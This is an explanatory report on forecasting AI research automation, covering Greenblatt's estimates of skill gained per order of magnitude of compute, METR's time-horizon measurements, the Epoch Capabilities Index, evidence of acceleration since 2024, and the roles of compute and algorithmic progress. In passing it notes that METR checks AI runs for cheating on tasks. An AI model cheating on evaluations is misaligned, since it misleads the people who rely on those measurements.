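Greenblatt's other two sources give much higher returns. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, learned Go by playing against itself. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, its rating rose from 2400, around the 1,000th best human, to 4000, somewhat better than the best human. With 100,000 to 1 million serious players, the distance from 1,000th to best is at most about 1.9 SD. The program covered that distance with a little under 3 times the compute, or about 4 SD per OOM.

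Greenblatt settles on 2 to 4 SD per OOM because a single training run can make progress look too fast. Developers usually shrink a model's learning steps towards the end of a run, which improves performance late on, and a model that is the wrong size for a short run may look inefficient early on. The final AlphaGo Zero used a larger network and apparently needed more compute to reach the same two ratings. The program also searches through possible continuations before each move. Greenblatt thinks the return without that search might be closer to 1 SD per OOM, and he is unsure whether play with or without search is more like AI research.

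The estimate from brains starts with the correlation between brain size and IQ. People whose brains are 1 SD larger than average have IQs about 0.3 SD higher, and 1 SD of brain size is about 12% of volume. About 20 successive increases of 12% make a brain ten times as large. If training compute is proportional to brain volume, a tenfold increase in compute is worth 20 × 0.3 = 6 SD of IQ.

A different way of matching brains to models halves this estimate to 3 SD per OOM. AI developers who make a model ten times larger also train it on about ten times more data, which takes 100 times the compute, so one OOM of compute increases model size by only half an OOM. The number of synapses may also grow faster than brain volume. A larger brain would then represent more additional compute than its size suggests, which would lower the gain per OOM further. The correlation between brain size and IQ probably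 reflects other causes too. Ageing shrinks the brain and also lowers IQ in other ways, and people with fewer harmful mutations may have both larger and better-functioning brains. On the other hand, the estimate could be too low because people with larger brains do not get more experience to learn from, whereas a developer can scale up data along with the model. Greenblatt's range is 2 to 6 SD. The calculation extends a weak correlation among people whose brains differ in size by some tens of percent to a tenfold difference, and he doesn't give it much weight.

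### Why 1.2 and not 1

Greenblatt estimates about 1 SD per OOM from the language models. He says he chose a higher figure partly because Go and the brain show that higher returns are possible, and partly because the o-series models scaled up RL without scaling up pretraining in proportion, which probably wasted some of the gain. He also argues that if AI has already become good enough to automate research, that is some evidence that returns to effective compute are high.

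The last argument depends on when full automation happens. AI with low returns per OOM could also automate research eventually, after more OOMs, so full automation is evidence of high returns only if it comes early, for example in 2028 rather than 2045. Greenblatt says he would be sympathetic to a lower number, especially if no major new method appears along the way, and that his estimate for AI at its present level is probably substantially lower. The exam results overall suggest a figure below 1 SD, and the Codeforces results come from an unusually favourable domain, so 1.2 seems somewhat high based on the language-model evidence alone.

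### Comparing the two routes

The 7.2 SD from this route and the 7.5 SD from counting gaps both begin with the same amount of progress, since five years are about six OOMs. The amount therefore cancels out, and only the rate of return is left to compare. The gap calculation supposes a gain of 3 SD in two years, or about 2.4 OOMs, which already implies

3 / (2 × 1.2) = 1.25 SD per OOM

If Greenblatt had assumed three years per gap in his hypothetical example, the implied return would have been about 0.8 SD per OOM. So the agreement shows only that the example is consistent with his estimate.

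A measured crossing would add a good deal of evidence. The table converts each estimate into the time AI should need to cross a 3 SD gap at the baseline pace.

| Basis of the estimate | SD per OOM | Gain from six OOMs, in SD | Years to cross a 3 SD gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, by Greenblatt's reckoning | 0.67–1 | 4–6 | 2.5–3.8 |
| o1-preview to o3 on Codeforces | 1.3 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Greenblatt's overall estimate | 1.2 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
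| AlphaGo Zero | 2–4 | 12–24 | 0.6–1.3 |
| Brain size and IQ | 2–6 | 12–36 | 0.4–1.3 |

The estimates from Go and brains would be clearly wrong for AI research if AI needed three and a half years of progress to get from the median researcher to the best, and those from exam results would be clearly wrong if it needed six months.

The direct route is better for forecasters who know the compute well, and at present these are mostly the developers. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted its final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and its success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. A company with such a series of models could give them all the same research tasks and measure the skill gained per OOM under controlled conditions, well before full automation. It would still have to use one definition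 of effective compute throughout, whereas in Greenblatt's evidence the comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 uses mostly training compute, the Codeforces comparison uses RL compute, and the six OOMs he multiplies by are software progress of every kind. Redwood Research notes that algorithms improve by a factor of about 3 a year when measured by error in predicting text, and perhaps 4.5 when measured by performance on the tasks people care about. Over five years the two rates differ by almost 0.9 OOMs, or about 1 SD at 1.2 SD per OOM.

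Outsiders usually know when a model came out and can test it themselves, but have to guess at its compute, as with o3 and Deep Think. The calculation in years therefore works better for them once they have a good measurement of the recent pace. It also includes gains that are hard to express as compute, such as better practice problems for RL or a better way of choosing among candidate solutions, provided these gains keep arriving at about the same rate.

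## Measuring the past pace of capability progress

The calculation in years needs a long record of capability on one scale, and exams like those GPT-4 took soon become too easy to provide it. Forecasters therefore rely mainly on two series that cover several years: METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many tests.

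### Time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first times people on each task. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times (the average of their logarithms, converted back into time), so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.

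For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success.

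Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and β is 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. A 15-minute task is two halvings below the horizon, so the model's chance of success is σ(1.2), or 77%. On a four-hour task its chance is 23%. The same curve gives a horizon at any success rate, and this model's 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. METR finds very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a human newcomer two hours. METR's contractors had never seen the project before, so someone who already knew it would probably have been faster. AI agents are also usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model's chance of success can be far from 50% on individual tasks near its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed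 at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

ECI solves a different problem, which is how to compare models that have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which resembles the statistics behind exams where candidates answer different questions. They assume that

score = σ(α(C − D))

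C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty, both on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Each test has its own slope α, which depends on how much its questions vary in difficulty. When α is high, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot.

This method can place two models on one scale even if they have taken no test in common. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have α = 1, and one model has taken both, scoring 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. Since σ(2) is 0.88, that model's capability is 2 units above the easy test's difficulty and equal to the hard test's, so the hard test is 2 units harder. Model A has taken only the easy test and scored 73%, which puts it 1 unit above that test. Model B has taken only the hard test and scored 27%, which puts it 1 unit below the hard test and therefore 1 unit above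 the easy one. Models A and B are equally capable, even though A's score is almost three times B's.

Nobody knows α or D beforehand, so a computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to find the best fit to the known scores. Epoch AI now does this with 59 benchmarks and 264 models. It leaves out any model with fewer than four scores and all models from before 2023, for which data are sparse. The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful.

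The fit uses no information about release dates or compute, so nothing in the method forces the best models onto a straight line over time, yet they roughly follow one. The method reduces each model's ability to a single number, which Ho, Denain and colleagues found worked badly in some cases. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that required interpreting images.

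The two series agree fairly well. Ho, Denain and colleagues found a high correlation (R² = 0.85) between their capability scores and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. When ECI launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. But the agreement is not fully independent evidence, because METR's time horizon is one of the 59 benchmarks in ECI.

### The measured slopes

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Five months later, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to that point. METR revised its whole series in January 2026 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,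 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3× |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9× |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 | 135 days | 6.5× |
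| METR, January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |
| METR, November 2026 | recent | 3.6 months | 10× |

The November figure is slower than January's figure for models since 2024, so the table does not show a steadily rising pace. Short windows contain few models, so a single release can change the slope considerably.

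The measured pace also depends on the choice of tasks. In January METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Most of the difference came from re-scoring models that had not changed. The horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The growth in horizon between these two models, released 21 months apart, was therefore 59-fold on the new task set instead of 16-fold, which shortens the implied doubling time from 5.2 months to 3.6. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

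Epoch AI initially found that the best models' ECI scores rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Its latest analysis instead separates reasoning models from non-reasoning models. It finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. At 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every ten months at 6.

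The newest data are above that line. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, beating the previous record of 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the frontier gained 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year. Bogaart and colleagues warn that Fable's score is just one data point.

Progress is much slower when models have to answer without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5.5 a horizon of about three minutes under that condition, and the horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019. A forecaster who thinks the ability to work without written reasoning limits research would therefore measure a pace about three times slower than METR's latest estimate.

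### Why the best models are the hardest to measure

METR (2026) noted in a progress report that its original tasks mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, so it has to build longer ones as models improve. The January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest. Measuring human times is expensive. Having two people each attempt 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialist labour, in addition to the work of designing the tasks and checking that the scoring works.

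Error ranges become very wide when a test has few long tasks. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says the range is so wide because the model had nearly exhausted the test. The top of the range is 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. That equals 13 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and more than two years at the older seven-month pace. In May, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

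The tasks added in November extend the range but don't remove the problem. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the human times for them are mostly estimates. METR also added a few tasks that require judgement, such as designing an AI evaluation that METR could use. Its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations good enough. There are too few of these tasks to say how fast models are improving at them, which is a limitation for forecasts about AI research.

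Errors in the human times affect the estimated pace less than they affect the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's results while allowing for failed human attempts and for the uncertainty of times based on only a few attempts. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't change how fast they grow.

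An error in the human times that grows with task length would affect the measured pace. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the human times for those tasks are too short, so the latest models' horizons are also too short and the true pace is faster than the measured one.

METR's chart may also overstate the pace of progress on real work. The writer Ramez Naam, whose analysis Faisal summarises, used internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the length of tasks their models complete 80% of the time in practice. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times higher than his for Google and 41 times higher for OpenAI. The doubling time is still right if that factor is constant, but if it is growing, AI is improving more slowly at real work than at METR's tasks.

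ECI doesn't require timing people, but it also has problems measuring the most capable models. Few models do well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so the difficulty of these benchmarks is uncertain, and Ho, Denain and colleagues think their method probably overestimates it. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes the models look more capable than they are. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a new version of the index that at least gives better-justified uncertainties. It gives only a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, but a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The change moved scores by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

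### Did progress speed up in 2024?

A forecaster who extrapolates the past pace of progress needs to know whether that pace has changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this with four measures of capability: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index made from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code under tight limits.

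Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the data from 2023 onwards. The simplest is a straight line. Another uses separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, and a third is a line that may bend once. The other five get steeper over time, ranging from a curve that accelerates only slightly to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

A curve with more adjustable parameters nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the first few AI models, compared its predictions with the models released over the next six months, then added one more model and repeated this. A forecaster at the time would have had to work in a similar way. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, for example by using only record-setting models or only the largest developers' main releases, and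 reached the same broad conclusions each time.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The pair of separate lines predicted best overall, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and a slope two to three times steeper afterwards. But several of the steadily accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the exact rate remains uncertain. The choice between lines and curves matters for counting in years, because a forecaster can extend the second line at a definite recent pace, while on an accelerating curve each year brings more progress than the last.

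WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because models get only five attempts at each task and no external tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. The WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the test could easily have missed a change. Still, the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by reinforcement learning. Tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

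One objection is that the tests caused the 2024 break. Newer tests may separate strong models more sharply than older tests did, so the same real improvement would produce a bigger gain in the index. ECI's slope parameter α is supposed to correct for this, but α is estimated from few scores when a test is new. Suppose a model improves from 50% to 73% on a new test. If the true α is 1, the model's capability has risen by 1 unit, but if the fit mistakenly sets α at 0.5, the gain looks like 2 units. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has units of constant size.

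Some evidence supports the objection. METR's revision in January showed that new tasks alone can change the measured pace by a fifth. ECI's older slope also depends on less than two years of models, since the index starts in 2023. Epoch AI estimated that slope at 8 points a year in its first analysis and 6 in its second.

A tenfold increase in time horizon can also reflect different amounts of improvement, depending on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that for AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take them 2 minutes. So a model can go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

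But this effect can't explain the fast pace since early 2025, because the best models had already passed the easy stretch. In METR's revised series, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes that November. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months, all in the range where Fithian finds difficulty rising almost linearly. (The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes, so the doubling time could be anywhere from 2.5 to 6 months.) If anything, the easy stretch made progress in 2023 and 2024 look too fast, which would mean the later acceleration was larger than it appears in the raw figures.

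The timing of the break at different companies also counts against the objection. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist separated the ECI record by company and found that only OpenAI's models had accelerated in 2024. Anthropic's models kept improving at their old pace until late 2025, when it roughly doubled too. Sharper tests would have stretched both companies' scores at about the same time. The evidence for Anthropic is sparse and noisy, but together with Epoch AI's finding that the break depends on the type of model, it makes a mere measurement artefact unlikely.

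The size of the break is less certain than its existence. Epoch AI's first analysis found that ECI's pace nearly doubled, but that METR's time horizon grew only 40% faster from October 2024. Changes in the tests may well explain part of that difference.

### Choosing the window

Because the pace changed, the number of years of progress a given improvement represents depends on which part of the record the forecaster uses. The table converts two recent gains into years of progress at the older and the newer pace.

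| Gain | Years at the older pace | Years at the newer pace | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 ECI points, from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.0 (at 6 points a year) | 1.7 (at 14 points a year) | 1.25 years |
| Time horizon from 1 hour to 27 hours | 2.8 (doubling every 7 months) | 1.4 (doubling every 3.6 months) | about 1.7 years |

The calendar times show that these slopes are rough. Recent progress has been somewhat faster than the newer pace when measured by ECI and somewhat slower when measured by the time horizon, although the two endpoints of the time-horizon comparison come from different sets of tasks.

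The difference between the older and newer paces becomes very large in a five-year forecast. The older pace adds 30 ECI points and the newer one adds 70, which are 1.5 and 3.5 times the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The time horizon doubles about 8.6 times at the older pace, multiplying it by about 380, and about 16.7 times at the newer one, multiplying it by about 100,000. At 2,000 working hours per year, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about five working years at the older pace or about 1,400 at the newer one. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* similarly contrasts recent growth of about 10 times a year with growth of about 3 times a year before 2024.

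The forecaster also has to count future progress in years of the same pace as those used to measure the slope. Suppose someone estimates that an automated company will make five years of progress at the pace before reasoning models, but multiplies by the slope measured since those models arrived. The forecast will be 70 points when it should be 30. The opposite mistake is just as easy. Greenblatt's five years are at the pace of mid-2025, so they should be multiplied by the rate of capability progress in the years around 2025, not the average since 2019.

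Recent data can't simply replace the older data, because AI's own work may have sped up the latest progress. Cotra reports that METR found a doubled pace at Anthropic over the year from October 2025. To the extent that AI caused the doubling, those months don't belong in the baseline. But a window that ends before September 2024 leaves out reasoning models, which human researchers developed and which are as much a part of ordinary progress as earlier breakthroughs.

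That leaves roughly September 2024 to October 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 on ECI at the start of this period, and GPT-5 scored 150 eleven months later, a pace of about 15 points a year. But the 90% interval for o1-mini's score runs from 133 to 138, and with that uncertainty alone, the pace could be anywhere from 13 to 19 points a year. A longer window would reduce this kind of error and average over more breakthroughs, but it would also include years when companies built and trained models quite differently.

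## What produced the past pace, and what happens if it changes

A trend over calendar time doesn't show what caused it. The past pace depended on growing compute and staff and on better algorithms and data. It will continue only if those causes do, or if something replaces them. Growth in compute will probably slow within a few years.

### The inputs behind a year of progress

One year's growth in effective compute is a product of three factors:

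growth in effective compute = growth in training spending × growth in compute per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, and each dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance as a year earlier. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth Epoch AI measures for training compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year (5 × 3). That is 1.18 orders of magnitude, of which compute contributes 0.70 and algorithms 0.48.

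The formula has no separate term for researchers because they contribute by improving the algorithms. Their number has also grown quickly, though estimates of the rate differ. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a figure of 1.6-fold a year for OpenAI's staff, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites about 2.4-fold a year for the headcount of AI laboratories since the release of ChatGPT.

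Forecasters multiply different factors and get very different results. Genewein and colleagues use tenfold growth, which they describe as at the low end of published estimates. Greenblatt uses 15. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reaches 30 by including a factor of 3 for post-training, meaning everything a developer does to a model after its main training run on text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess that software improves tenfold a year when post-training is included. Multiplying that by fivefold growth in compute gives 50.

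| Growth in effective compute per year | Five years, in OOMs | Six OOMs, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 15× | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| 30× | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| 50× | 8.5 | 3.5 |

A higher rate in this table doesn't mean that AI will be more capable after five years, because the gain in skill observed over the past year is the same however one counts the OOMs. If that gain was 1.4 SD, each OOM was worth 1.2 SD at 15× a year and about 0.8 SD at 50×, and five more such years add 7 SD in both cases. Forecasters go wrong when they combine figures from sources that count OOMs differently. Someone who takes six OOMs from a source that counts 50× a year, and 1.2 SD per OOM from one that counts 15×, will predict a gain of 7.2 SD, when the first source's six OOMs were worth only 5 SD. Counting in years avoids this mistake as long as nobody converts from OOMs.

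### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tried to work out how much a slowdown in compute would delay METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon H depends on training compute C multiplied by an algorithmic factor A, so

growth of H = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

Growth here means the increase in a quantity's logarithm, and ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% with algorithms unchanged.

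The second part of the model explains where better algorithms come from. Researchers find them by running experiments, which need compute of their own, and each improvement may make the next one harder to find. Over time this gives

growth of A = r × growth of experiment compute

where r is a constant. If training and experiment compute both grow at a rate g, the horizon grows at ε(1 + r)g. Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of the horizon, because it slows the algorithms as well as the training runs.

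This works only if ε is constant, which Whitfill and colleagues tested on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ greatly in training compute but share nearly the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. On logarithmic scales, the plot of horizon against compute was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation within the groups, and 95% after a correction for models whose size didn't suit the amount of their training data. The slope was 0.454, so ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8.

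To estimate dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's 2025 projections of its compute spending, in which growth continues at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. In their model, AI reaches a one-month horizon in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would if the earlier trend continued. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown delays distant milestones more because more of the progress toward them happens after it begins. Suppose the horizon doubles every 7 months until 2028 and every 14 months afterwards. A milestone two doublings beyond the 2028 level then arrives 14 months late, and one six doublings beyond it arrives three and a half years late. The delays also grow if returns to compute diminish, and the two model families gave weak evidence that they do. In a version of the model that allows for diminishing returns, a one-week horizon arrives seven years late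 instead of two.

The model leaves out research labour, both human and AI. Adding human researchers makes little difference, since Whitfill and colleagues estimate that halving compute growth would then reduce the horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%. Leaving out AI researchers matters a great deal for Greenblatt's scenario, in which they take the place of growing compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption rules out a takeoff driven by software alone. A forecaster can therefore use the model to estimate how a slowdown would affect the years before full automation, but not as evidence against rapid progress afterwards.

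The model also fits the record since 2025 poorly. Training compute has grown at a roughly steady rate since 2020, yet the horizon's doubling time has fallen from seven months to under four. At METR's latest rate, a 27-hour horizon would grow to a working month, about 167 hours, in the second half of 2027, well before either date in the forecast. A slowdown in compute growth could still slow progress as much as the model implies, but something besides compute has clearly been speeding up the trend.

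Growth in compute hasn't yet slowed much for the leading companies, although growth in the supply of chips has. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

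The leading companies can increase their compute faster than the world's supply of chips grows for a while, by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If a company with an eighth of the total grew its compute fivefold a year while world capacity grew 2.6-fold, it would have nearly nine tenths of the total by the end of 2028. Moving compute from serving customers to training would let training compute keep growing quickly for somewhat longer.

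Training runs have also become longer, and this can't continue indefinitely either. Estimates that leave out run length are lower than Epoch AI's fivefold. *Slowdown After 2028* finds that the raw compute of the largest training systems grows about 3.55-fold a year. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research in May 2025, got 3.5 by multiplying growth in spending by growth in compute per dollar. He expected runs to get a little shorter if anything, because a company halfway through a long run can't use the improvements its researchers have found since it started.

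Small differences in the annual growth rate become large over five years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that fivefold annual growth until 2030 would allow training runs about 3,000 times larger than today's. With 2.5-fold annual growth, they would be about 100 times larger after five years.

A forecaster can convert such a slowdown into years of progress at the earlier pace. If compute growth falls from 5× to 2.5× a year, compute contributes 0.40 OOMs a year instead of 0.70. If algorithms still improve 3× a year, a calendar year then brings about three quarters of a year of progress. If algorithms slow in proportion to compute, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a calendar year brings only 0.57 years of progress.

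Slower compute growth changes the gap calculation in the opposite direction from AI's help. Suppose AI takes two calendar years to get from the median researcher to the best, while slow compute growth holds the pace of progress to 0.57 of the baseline. The crossing then takes 2 × 0.57 = 1.14 years of progress at the baseline pace, so five years at that pace would cover 4.4 such gaps. A forecaster who didn't notice the slowdown would get 2.5. In practice, slow compute growth and AI's help could occur together, and their effects on the calendar trend would partly cancel out.

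### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ even more than estimates of compute. The estimates Epoch AI collected for pretraining run from 1.1× to 300× a year, including error ranges. The central estimates are closer together, and much of the remaining difference is due to their measuring different things.

The older figure of about 3× a year, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, is based on models' error in predicting text. Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5× using time horizon instead. They estimate how much effective compute must have grown to produce the observed growth in horizon, given their slope of 0.454, then subtract the growth in actual training compute. Their figure includes some gains from post-training, but its 95% interval runs from about 2× to 37×.

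Ho, Denain and colleagues, whose method for combining benchmarks underlies ECI, get about 6×. They write a model's capability as

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

The slope k comes from families of Llama models that share a training recipe, and averages 0.168. The term b measures how good the recipe is. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching that gain with compute alone would have taken about 6 times as much compute each year (exp(0.297/0.168)). The estimate is sensitive to k; it is 4× a year with only the Llama 2 family and 20× with only Llama 3.1. Tracking the models with the best recipes at each date, instead of the most capable models, raises the average from 6× to 9×.

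The same analysis gives a rough estimate that better recipes would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed, where one unit is about the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The frontier actually rose by about 0.55 units a year, so software accounted for a little over half of the progress. At that rate, an automated company with frozen compute would need about nine years of software progress to match five years of overall progress. Greenblatt's own estimate was very roughly eight years. The uncertainty is large, since the software contribution could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

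Estimates are much higher in studies of catching up, which measure how quickly the compute needed to match an already demonstrated capability falls. Epoch AI lists a median estimate of 16× a year, and a different weighting of the same data gives nearly 60×. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because a developer knows the goal is achievable and can often train on the outputs of the model that first reached it, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. But distillation requires an existing larger model, so it can't advance the frontier by itself.

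These estimates can also go badly wrong when two models come out close together. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving in one month extrapolates to a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year. The example is extreme, but it shows how much an estimate can depend on one inefficient model.

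The next table uses these rates to show how long software alone would take to deliver Greenblatt's six OOMs at the old pace. METR's 5× is an assumption Thomas Kwa makes in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

| Estimate | What it measures | Rate per year | Years to six OOMs with compute frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Predicting text | 3× | 12.6 |
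| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5× | 11.0 |
| METR | Software efficiency, assumed | 5× | 8.6 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmarks, most capable models | 6× | 7.7 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmarks, best recipes | 9× | 6.3 |
| Epoch AI | All training, one author's guess | 10× | 6.0 |

The catch-up estimates don't belong in this table because the automated company will be at the frontier, with nobody ahead of it to copy. It will care about performance at research and will use post-training, so the 3× estimate for predicting text is probably too low. That leaves roughly 5× to 10× a year. But all these rates come from a period when compute was growing, which may matter more than the differences between them.

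### Improvements that need scale

A simple multiplier such as 3× a year implies that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that this isn't true of the Transformer, the most important improvement of the past decade and the network design behind nearly all current language models. The paper compared it with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time.

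Gundlach and colleagues trained small LSTMs and Transformers and measured how much more compute the LSTM needed to reach the same error. It needed 7.9 times as much at a fairly high error, and 29 times as much at a lower error, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolating to the compute that developers used in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a factor of about 77. For the compute used in 2023, they extrapolate a gain of 352 times from the new design alone. An earlier version of the paper gave 6, 28 and 91 instead of 7.9, 29 and 77, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses those earlier figures.

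An improvement whose gain grows with compute can look like continuing progress long after its discovery. If the gain triples with every tenfold increase in compute, a company that increases its compute fivefold a year will see the measured gain grow about 2.2-fold a year, even if its researchers find nothing new. Gundlach and colleagues think that most of the measured progress from 2012 to 2023 came from improvements of this kind. They can account for a total gain of 3,360-fold at the compute of 2023, but only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ operations, a very small training run. The many smaller improvements they tested, such as better optimisers, together added less than a tenfold gain. The effects of those improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a total gain of 21.7-fold over the LSTM, but the actual total was 7.9-fold.

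This suggests a slower baseline rate of progress for a company with frozen compute. Forethought, a research organisation, calculates from the paper's first version that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 7 months along the historical path of growing compute, but only every 13 months with compute held at 10¹⁸ operations. At the slower rate, human researchers would need nearly 22 years to improve efficiency by six orders of magnitude, instead of under 12. Almost all of the progress at fixed compute came from the Transformer, so without another discovery on that scale, it would take much longer.

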